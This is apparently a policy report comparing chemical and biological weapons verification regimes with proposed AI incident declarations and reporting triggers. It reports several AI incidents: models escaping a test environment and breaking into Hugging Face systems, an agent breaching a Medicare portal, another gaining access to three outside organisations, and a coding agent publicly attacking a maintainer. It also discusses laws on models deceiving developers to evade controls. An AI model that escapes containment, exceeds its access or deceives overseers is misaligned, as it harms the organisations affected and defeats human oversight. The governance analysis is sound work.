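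Within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must file an initial declaration stating whether it has chemical weapons or factories for making them, where they are, and how it plans to destroy them. After that, it reports on its chemical industry every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, gives the usual deadlines: 31 March for the past year's activities, 1 November for the next year's plans, and five days' notice of anything added to those plans.

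The industry reports rely on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The schedules roughly reflect how much commercial use a chemical has and how relevant it is to warfare, according to a UK government guide for inspected companies (2016).

- Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little other use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection.
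- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial use that could also serve as weapons or ingredients. One of them, thiodiglycol, goes into inks but can also be used to make mustard gas.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics.

States must also declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because their owners could switch many of these plants to more dangerous products.

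The lists can fall behind events. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which no schedule listed. It was already illegal as a weapon, but nobody had to declare it. States changed Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set out what states had to report as a result.

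### One plant and its thresholds

Schedule 1 chemicals have their own, stricter rules. For other chemicals, the convention sets a yearly amount above which a state must declare a plant site, and usually a higher amount above which inspectors may visit it.

| Type of chemical | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with a star | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
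| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Indian authority's *Thresholds* states that the inspection level is generally ten times the declaration level. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2, as the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) confirms, but less than seven for Schedule 3.

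Suppose an ink factory uses thiodiglycol, which is listed in part B of Schedule 2. The Schedule 2 rules apply to the factory if its use exceeded a threshold in any of the past three calendar years.

| Year | Thiodiglycol used | Declared? | Open to routine inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 tonnes | No | No |
| 2 | 4 tonnes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 12 tonnes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 tonnes | Yes | Yes |
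| 5 | 0.5 tonnes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.5 tonnes | No | No |

Using 12 tonnes in year 3 keeps the factory open to inspection for three years, so its owner cannot avoid a visit by cutting back right after submitting the declaration. Planned use also counts, so if the factory had announced in year 2 that it would use 12 tonnes in year 3, inspectors could have come sooner.

Inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that the plant is doing nothing the convention forbids. Suppose the factory bought 12 tonnes of the chemical, but its ink accounts for only nine. The inspectors would look for the other three in the storage tanks, the waste records and the sales ledger, and could take samples. This accounting works because chemicals can be weighed, and any missing amount must have gone somewhere.

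Inspectors visit most plants only rarely. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, and nearly 5,000 plants were subject to inspection. At that rate, an average plant would be inspected about once every 20 years, although riskier plants are inspected more often. Inspectors choose Schedule 3 sites at random, under the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

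A government could also spread its use of thiodiglycol over several small factories. If five each used 0.9 tonnes, none would pass the threshold. States also report their total national imports and exports, which gives the OPCW a partial check because it can compare them with what trading partners report. These figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different customs rules, so a mismatch proves little by itself.

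### Why nearly every state joined

Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their weapons, the chemical convention gives every party the same duties. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stockpiles, had to destroy them. Both missed the final extended deadline of April 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Even so, eight states destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents under inspection.

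Most other states had far less to change. Fewer than half of the parties have chemical plants to declare, and the rest mainly have to confirm that they have nothing, name a national authority and pass a law. A single treaty can therefore impose heavy obligations on a few states and light ones on many without creating separate classes of member. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, has 189 parties, almost as many as the Chemical Weapons Convention. This fits the finding by Bernauer and colleagues that monitoring does not noticeably deter states from joining.

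States that stay out of the convention also lose suppliers and customers, unlike outsiders in Barrett's pollution model, who get the benefits without contributing. Since 2000, the convention has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Members also need assurances about the final use before they export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members. American chemical companies warned that they could lose $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied for the convention. The Senate approved it in April 1997, days before it took effect. Despite the trade limits, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

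Companies also needed to know that inspectors would not leave with their recipes. The Indian authority's manual for inspection escorts tells officials to keep visits within the inspectors' mandate and to protect the plant's confidential information. For the most intrusive visits, the convention has rules on "managed access", which allow the host to:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons;
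- log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain scheduled chemicals or their traces;
- let inspectors pick a certain number of rooms at random instead of entering all of them.

The OPCW's instruments can also run in a mode that reports only chemicals of interest and hides the rest of a sample's contents. An inspector can then learn that a reactor has never made a nerve agent without learning what the reactor is used for.

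States with little industry receive training, equipment and a promise of help if someone attacks them with chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) gives officials practical guidance on the declaration forms. This support is modest compared with the money that developing countries received under the ozone agreement, but the convention also requires much less of them.

### What Syria left out

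Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after rockets carrying sarin had killed as many as 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It disclosed 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025). The declared chemicals left the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors eventually confirmed that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed.

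Syria's declaration was badly incomplete. Bashar al-Assad's government amended it 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (Global Issues, 2025). The government also kept using chemical weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) lists a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. In 2021 the other parties suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention.

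Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors visit sites and copy archives. By May 2026 the OPCW suspected that more than 100 locations had played a part in the programme, besides the 26 that Syria had declared. Its report for that month, OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), describes what inspectors had found:

- Barrels buried in the ground contained chemical warfare agents.
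- Undeclared sites in the north and centre of the country held dozens of bombs and rockets.
- Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria reported them, and the army was investigating.
- Of the 26 gaps that inspectors had raised since 2014, they had resolved only seven.

On 4 June the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the finds included rockets of the type used in Ghouta, according to Flatoff. That month, Syria expanded its declaration to include a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. Inspectors checked the inventory against the new entries and in August confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to a UN briefing, *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The American delegate described the bombs awaiting destruction as empty, but the convention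 counts munitions designed for chemical agents as chemical weapons even when unfilled. In early November inspectors found what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

The search in Syria is far from over. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) announced a complete inventory of sites, equipment and munitions, but its staff had to leave the country for several weeks that spring because of the war in the region. Earlier Israeli bombing of known chemical weapons sites may have destroyed evidence along with weapons. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a "100-percent accurate declaration".

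The parties restored Syria's rights in July 2026, before the declaration was complete. In 2021 they had required Syria to close every gap first, but in November 2025 they let the OPCW's executive council decide on the basis of progress instead. By then the government responsible for the concealment had gone, and keeping the old condition would have punished its successor for gaps it had inherited. Chayes and Chayes would probably have approved, since the remaining problem was largely a lack of capacity.

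In a smaller case, Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities declared more mustard agent and several hundred munitions that his government had kept back for almost eight years.

In Syria, inspectors knew for more than a decade that the declaration was wrong, because samples and documents contradicted it, but they could not find the missing weapons while the government obstructed them. In Libya, the declared stock was real and inspectors were overseeing its destruction, which may have made the declaration more convincing than it should have been.

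### Late reports and the inspection that no state has requested

Some gaps in declarations result from delay rather than hidden weapons. The United States, a rich state that had championed the convention, should have filed its first industry declarations in 1997, but Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and it filed them in 2000, about three years late. Other parties were also slow, and until a state files, nobody can tell whether it has nothing to declare or has not looked. Requiring states to file even when they have nothing to declare at least shows which ones have not reported.

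The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any party can demand one at any site in another party's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's executive council can stop it only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state cannot refuse the visit, though it can use managed access to limit what inspectors see. Inspectors may also have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before they can enter the site.

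No state is publicly known to have requested such an inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect. A request is an accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. The request may also reveal what the accuser's spies know, and the accused state can respond with a request of its own. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm which poison the attackers had used but did not request an inspection in Russia. In Syria, the OPCW relied on special missions instead.

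Some governments have weakened challenge inspections in their own law. The American act that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating. But no state has ever requested one, and the first request becomes harder to make over time because it would look like a dramatic escalation. An AI agreement would probably do better to include routine visits from the beginning than to depend on a right to demand inspections in a crisis.

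### Biological weapons: returns that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a vast secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Talks on adding a binding system of checks to the convention collapsed in 2001.

Since 1987, states have instead submitted yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. They are politically expected to do so, but not legally bound. Shearer, Potter and colleagues found in *BWC confidence-building measures* that in every year before 2021, fewer than half of the parties submitted a report. Participation has since risen to 106 states in 2023 and 113 in 2024, or about 60 percent of the parties, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025).

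The convention's support unit presented more detailed figures at a meeting in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

| | 2020 | 2025, by mid-August |
|---|---|---|
| States that reported by the 15 April deadline | 39 | 67 |
| States that reported for the first time that year | 1 | 9 |
| States that had never reported | 62 | 35 |

According to the unit's head, many national officials say they do not report because they lack technical knowledge, staff or time. Some say they have no legal power to demand information from other ministries, let alone private laboratories. In a survey of about 60 officials at a 2024 workshop, almost half said they needed guidance or significant help with the forms, and 42 percent had been preparing returns for only one or two years.

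Training officials seems to increase reporting. Between 2022 and August 2025 the unit ran 55 training events for officials from 145 parties, and many states reported for the first time in those years. Training probably explains only part of the rise, because other things changed too, including a simpler online system and more attention to biological threats after COVID-19.

States also have little reason to prepare careful returns, because so few officials read them. In the same survey, 29 percent of respondents said they never looked at other countries' returns, and 30 percent said they hardly did. Only 7 percent read them regularly. About two-thirds of the returns in 2025 were also closed to the public, so outside experts could not read them. The head of the support unit told delegates that the returns were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification".

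States are still discussing whether to add real checks. They had agreed on more than 90 percent of the latest draft report by the end of August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but the draft mostly sets up further discussion of verification. The United States questioned the words "legally binding", and Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions. Because the group works by consensus, any one of them can block the report at the final session, due to open on 7 December 2026. In December 2025, procedural objections from Russia were enough to end the parties' annual meeting on the day it opened, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

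Politics and the nature of the materials both explain much of the difference between the two conventions. Equipment for making vaccines can also make biological weapons. A laboratory can also grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample and kill it all before an inspection, so a threshold in kilograms would be of little use.

### What inspectors could count in AI

Much of the chemical weapons system does not depend on measuring physical material. An AI agreement could include equal duties, a requirement to report even when there is nothing to declare, fixed deadlines, a national authority and protection of business secrets. Tonnage thresholds, stock accounting and proof of destruction are harder to transfer, because AI hardware resembles chemicals in only some of these respects and AI models have little in common with them.

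| | Chemicals | AI chips and data centres | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an inspector can measure | Tonnes | Chips and electricity use | File size, which says little about danger |
| Can trade figures be compared? | Yes | Yes, for chips | No, since a download crosses no customs post |
| Can a state prove destruction? | Yes | Yes | No, since another copy may exist |
| Do thresholds keep their meaning? | Mostly | No, since chips improve | No, since smaller models improve |

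Large computing sites are the most obvious candidates for a declaration. They need a lot of power and cooling, and many are visible from space, so declaring their location and capacity would often reveal little that rivals do not already know. The European Union already requires similar reports for environmental reasons. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use every year, except for sites that serve only defence or civil protection.

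A rough estimate shows what a size threshold would cover. EU law treats a model as potentially posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in a long training run and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power use.

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

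A site with 10,000 of these chips would need about 14 megawatts. A site at the European reporting level of 500 kilowatts could hold about 350 of them and would take more than two years to do the same training. A declaration threshold of 10 megawatts would cover the first site but not the second. But a developer could stay under the threshold by linking several smaller sites, like the government that spreads its thiodiglycol over five factories. Newer chips also do more with the same power, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold. They don't have this problem with phosgene, because a tonne of it is as dangerous now as it was in 1997.

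A threshold based on training would also miss some of the danger. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal did its damage while running. A declared data centre could host such an agent among millions of harmless tasks, and an inspector counting chips would see no change.

States could declare their frontier developers too. Several already collect some of the necessary information, though they define the group differently:

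- The European Union requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the 10²⁵ threshold, or once the company knows that it will.
- California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars have further duties, including regular summaries to the state of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
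- China requires companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before they offer them to the public.

A minimum declaration could ask each government for the names of the developers that meet its national test, the test itself, and an office to contact about each company. Host states could fill this in from existing records, and most other states would report "none". But different tests would leave gaps. For example, a register of public services would not include the internal model that the agent in the Medicare case used. The declaration would also miss a small company that adapts a powerful downloaded model, because the company might never reach a training or revenue threshold.

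Managed access would need rethinking as well. At a chemical plant, the host can log off its computers because inspectors have come to look at tanks and pipes, but in an AI data centre the computers are what inspectors would need to examine. They could count chips and read electricity meters without seeing any code, but they would not learn what the chips were calculating. To find that out, they would need access to logs or models, which are the developer's most valuable secrets and in some cases a military's.

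## Deciding which AI events must be reported

If states declared their data centres and developers, other states would know where an AI incident might start but not whether one had happened, so an agreement also needs a trigger, a rule for which events must be reported. By the end of 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had written triggers for frontier developers into law, although the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027. Most of these triggers depend on death, injury or very large losses, so they are poorly suited to the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without hurting anyone. A short list of events that developers must always report would have covered those break-ins. States with different laws could also agree on such a list more easily than on a definition of serious harm.

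### The rules in Europe and three American states

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
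- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act gives these developers no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does. Companies sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) lists OpenAI and Google among the signatories. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

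California's law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
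- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke such deception.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in lost or damaged property, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. But a theft of model weights or a loss of control must be reported if it injures even one person, and deception by a model must be reported even if no one is injured.

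Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's final law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), copies California's definition almost word for word but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company could not delay its report until it had finished its own investigation, as Fischer and Presta report OpenAI did over Medicare.

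An earlier version of the New York law covered more events, which National Law Review lists as the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, and its unauthorised use. These events counted if they showed a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), dropped this list. That presumably made it easier for companies to comply in both states, but it removed most of the early warning.

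Illinois used the same definition in *Public Act 104-0538*. Developers there must report to two recipients within 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

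| | EU AI Act and code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Harm required | Any of four kinds | Injury, death or huge losses, except for deception | As in California | As in California |
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days, under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
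| Near misses | Only as background to a serious incident | No, except some deception | No, except some deception | No, except some deception |

None of these laws requires anyone to warn a foreign government. California's officials may forward a report to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. New York's officials may send one to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. If California's rule had covered the Medicare breach, the 15-day deadline would have passed by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California's officials, who would not have had to pass it on.

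### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally when the models escaped the test environment and broke into part of the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office about the break-in, as *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts. It also published a technical report and let outside investigators examine the case.

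*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, reports that Californian officials said the breach fell below their reporting threshold. Nobody is known to have been injured, and nothing suggests losses close to a billion dollars, so only the rule on deception could have applied. But a model that escapes from a test can get around its developer's controls without deceiving anyone. For the rule to apply, the developer would also have to accept that the escape showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Although California's law names loss of control, models can escape a test and hack another company without triggering a report.

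Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach. One question is whether the harm was serious enough. Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach fits any of the four outcomes, though the Commission's non-binding guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Fischer and Presta cite Bastians and Herbosch in support, but those two concluded that this breach was reportable and that future ones might not be. Another question is whether the Act covers such tests, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

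This uncertainty seems to affect which reports the AI Office receives. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another case, the RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but the definition does little to help outsiders judge those reasons.

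Accounts also differ on how far EU enforcement has gone. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the AI Office had opened an investigation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising an October Euronews report, describes a milder step, in which the AI Office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information. The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also described the Commission as questioning the companies in late November. Reuters then relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. By early December, therefore, the Commission had questioned the companies but had apparently not yet opened a formal case.

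### Ten incidents and eight questions

A trigger can look sensible on paper and still miss the events it was written for. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, checked this by writing their own criteria and applying them to ten cases. They wanted to identify incidents that call for an international response, so their criteria are closer to a minimum obligation than the American laws are. They began with 27 possible criteria from AI laws and from rules on health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight questions:

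1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it was military?
3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a model's weights, or did a developer lose control?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it in the top two levels of a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
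7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. A yes to question 3 leads straight to escalation, even if no one has been harmed.

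| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude to spy on targets in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot conversations were linked to psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
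| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-written articles | Escalate |
| A pro-Russian network seeded the web with propaganda that chatbots then repeated | Escalate |

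Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the answers themselves, and they accept that other assessors might disagree, so the results are not a success rate. The cases that were hard to classify are more informative than the totals.

The discarded cases show how early questions can end an inquiry. The targeting case failed because existing rules exclude military AI, so the number of people harmed was never considered. The ricin case failed because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, though confirming this may take a long investigation. The health regulations avoid this problem by not requiring states to confirm a cause before reporting.

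The Grok images and the psychological harm were also difficult because each image or conversation was too minor to escalate on its own, so the assessors had to group them. Even then, neither case reached level 4 in any category of the published severity scale, although both reached level 3 in several. The decision to escalate therefore depended partly on judgement.

Gomez and colleagues did not include the Hugging Face breach. Under their third question it would probably have gone straight to escalation, because the models had escaped their developer's control.

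### How triggers miss harm

The study traces many of the missed cases to four habits in how lawmakers write triggers. The most important for frontier models is requiring a report only after harm is confirmed. Under the American laws, a developer whose weights are stolen must report the theft only if it results in death or injury. But a thief may use the model months later on computers the developer cannot see, so the developer may never learn that the condition has been met.

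Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. Always-report events work the same way, so a single case of smallpox is reportable because waiting for more cases would waste the time in which a warning is useful.

Reporting rules also tend to treat each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of the sexualised images an hour, but California's threshold applies to "a single incident" and the EU definition has no rule for adding incidents together. Under EU financial regulation, by contrast, banks must combine computer failures that share a root cause.

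Suppose a rule required reports of any AI incident that affected more than 100,000 people, and one flaw in a chatbot exposed the private messages of 30,000 people in each of five countries. No country would have a reportable incident on its own, but together they would have 150,000 victims. An international body could see that total when no national regulator would. A developer might still avoid the rule by attributing the leaks to different causes, so someone else would need enough detail to check whether the causes were the same. Grouping incidents across several developers would be harder, because their reports would have to use the same categories.

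Lawmakers also write tests that the people applying them cannot use. An engineer who sees a model misbehave cannot judge whether it has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's numerical thresholds are clearer, but they exclude many events, such as a break-in that affected 10,000 people and caused documented psychological harm. The financial rules fall between the two, with several lower thresholds, including more than 10 percent of clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, and losses above 100,000 euros.

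Finally, some harms have no clear beginning or end for a report to describe. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of a mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania. A reporting trigger based on that total would be met every week and would soon be uninformative. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes instead, as banks do with fraud losses. A developer would measure the usual rate and report any rise beyond an agreed tolerance.

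A longer measuring period makes it easier to tell a real rise from chance. As a rough example, suppose a developer checks a random sample of 100,000 users each week and usually finds 70 with such signs. Chance alone would typically move that number by about eight (the square root of 70). If the true rate rose by a fifth, the developer would expect to find 84, which is hard to distinguish from an unlucky week. Over four weeks, it would expect 336 cases instead of 280, while chance would typically account for a difference of only about 17. A rule that required a sustained rise would therefore produce fewer false alarms than one based on a single week, but the warning would come later.

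The tolerance would also mean little if developers measured different things. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has studied conversations that might leave users less able to act for themselves. A company could also lower its rate by changing the software that identifies these conversations. States would first need to agree on which categories to measure, so this kind of monitoring is poorly suited to a first agreement, even though it covers harms that no other trigger would cover.

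### Lists, numbers and general standards

Negotiators can define most triggers in one of three ways: they can list events, set a number or describe a standard.

| | List of events | Numerical threshold | General standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An AI agent enters another organisation's system without permission | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Serious harm to property |
| What it misses | Events that nobody foresaw | Smaller harms, and harms nobody has counted yet | Whatever the reporter considers minor |
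| How to evade it | Describe the event as something else | Count late, estimate low, or split one incident into several | Deny that the harm was serious |
| Can different states share it? | Usually | In part | With difficulty |

A general standard covers the most events in principle, but the company or state that has to report also decides whether the standard has been met, usually before anyone else knows what happened. The nuclear convention has this weakness, as the unexplained ruthenium cloud of 2017 showed. Standards also tend to depend on local law. China and the United States could not adopt the EU's test of fundamental rights, because it refers to EU law. Since 2023, China has required AI companies to report "illegal content" to the government (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). Few democracies would want to report on that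 basis, because what is illegal in China may be ordinary political speech elsewhere.

The same numerical threshold can represent very different levels of harm in different countries. Tonga's economy produces roughly half a billion dollars a year, so an AI incident could devastate the country without reaching California's billion-dollar threshold. A percentage, like the one in the financial rules, would adjust to a country's size. But reports could still come too late, because a government or company often learns the number of victims or the cost of the damage long after a warning would have been most useful.

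With a list of reportable events, the duty to report depends on what happened rather than how bad it was. "An AI agent entered another organisation's system without permission" means much the same in Canberra, Beijing and Brussels, and a developer can often tell from its own records whether it happened. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would both have met this trigger, but neither would have met California's. Companies would still dispute some cases. One might say that an agent had used a public web page in an unexpected way and had not entered anything. "Loss of control" would cause more disputes, because developers do not agree on how much disobedience counts.

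The larger drawback of a list is that it covers only the dangers its drafters already know about. A list written in early 2025 might well have left out agents that break into other companies during tests. General questions like those in the health regulations could fill some of the gaps, and states that disagreed about the questions would still share the list. Putting the list in an annex would make it easier to update.

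### Near misses and tests inside the company

Every trigger above becomes broader if it also covers near misses. In a brief, GovAI argues for including them. It notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies and the victims of the companies' AI agents, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It also argues that investigating such cases has taught developers how to build safer systems. Those lessons do not depend on how much damage an agent did. Shipping's reporting rules already cover near misses.

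Near misses have a minor place in European rules. Under the EU code, a developer includes information about them when it follows up on a serious incident. Gomez and colleagues point out in their longer analysis that this information may arrive in updates every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, or in a final report up to 60 days after it ends. A near miss with no accompanying serious incident may never lead to an incident report.

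The main objection is that recipients would get more reports than they could read. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching billions of runs. If only one run in a million counted as a near miss, two billion runs would produce 2,000 reports from one company. A large regulator might cope, but many states would have one official to read them all, and an urgent warning could easily be lost among the rest.

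Experience in aviation suggests that a large volume of reports is manageable if the right body receives them. Pilots and other staff in the United States send about 100,000 voluntary safety reports a year to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. Wei and Heim studied nine industries and found that few reporting systems both help people learn and hold them accountable. People who expect a fine have a reason to say less, so GovAI wants governments to try out legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. Such protection might be hard to justify to the victims of an incident, but it is easier to justify for a near miss, which has no victims.

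The objection to an international reporting duty remains despite aviation's numbers. A foreign government needs to know about an intrusion into its own systems, and perhaps about a weakness that affects several developers' models, but not about every agent that tried to bypass an access control and gave up. States could require immediate notification of a few kinds of near miss, such as a theft of weights with no known harm, and leave the rest to national regulators, who could share a summary a few times a year. This would probably lose some useful detail, but it would keep urgent reports few enough to read.

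GovAI also wants reporting rules to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. The strongest evidence for this is that both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches began inside OpenAI, with no customer involved. California's law already covers internal use, and its reporting form must include a question about it, but the harm thresholds still apply. It is less certain whether EU law covers these incidents, because it has an exemption for research.

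Developers often test models by trying to make them misbehave. If they had to report every time they succeeded, a careful company would look worse than one that hardly tested at all, and some companies might test less. This concern is reasonable, and California's exception for tests designed to provoke deception addresses part of it. A simpler dividing line would be whether the effects stayed within the developer's own systems. A lie told to testers in a sealed environment would count as a test result, which a national regulator may want to see. If the model reached someone else's computer, the event would be reportable even if it began as a test, because the test's purpose makes no difference to the computer's owner.

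## Detecting AI events that a state did not report

Even a well-written trigger produces no warning if the government that learns of an event does not report it. Other states can check some reporting duties directly, for example by testing whether a contact point answers, but they cannot check directly that a government has reported every serious event. For that they have to rely on other evidence, which in 2026 came mainly from public web records, outside testers and the developers themselves. This evidence exposed many incidents that no government had announced, but it reveals little about closed or military programmes.

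### From one government to another

A procedure for AI incidents, modelled on the older treaties, might run as follows:

1. The developer reports to an office that its home government has named.
2. That office works out which countries the event affects and alerts their contact points within a fixed number of hours.
3. Each contact point confirms receipt and finds the owner of the affected system.
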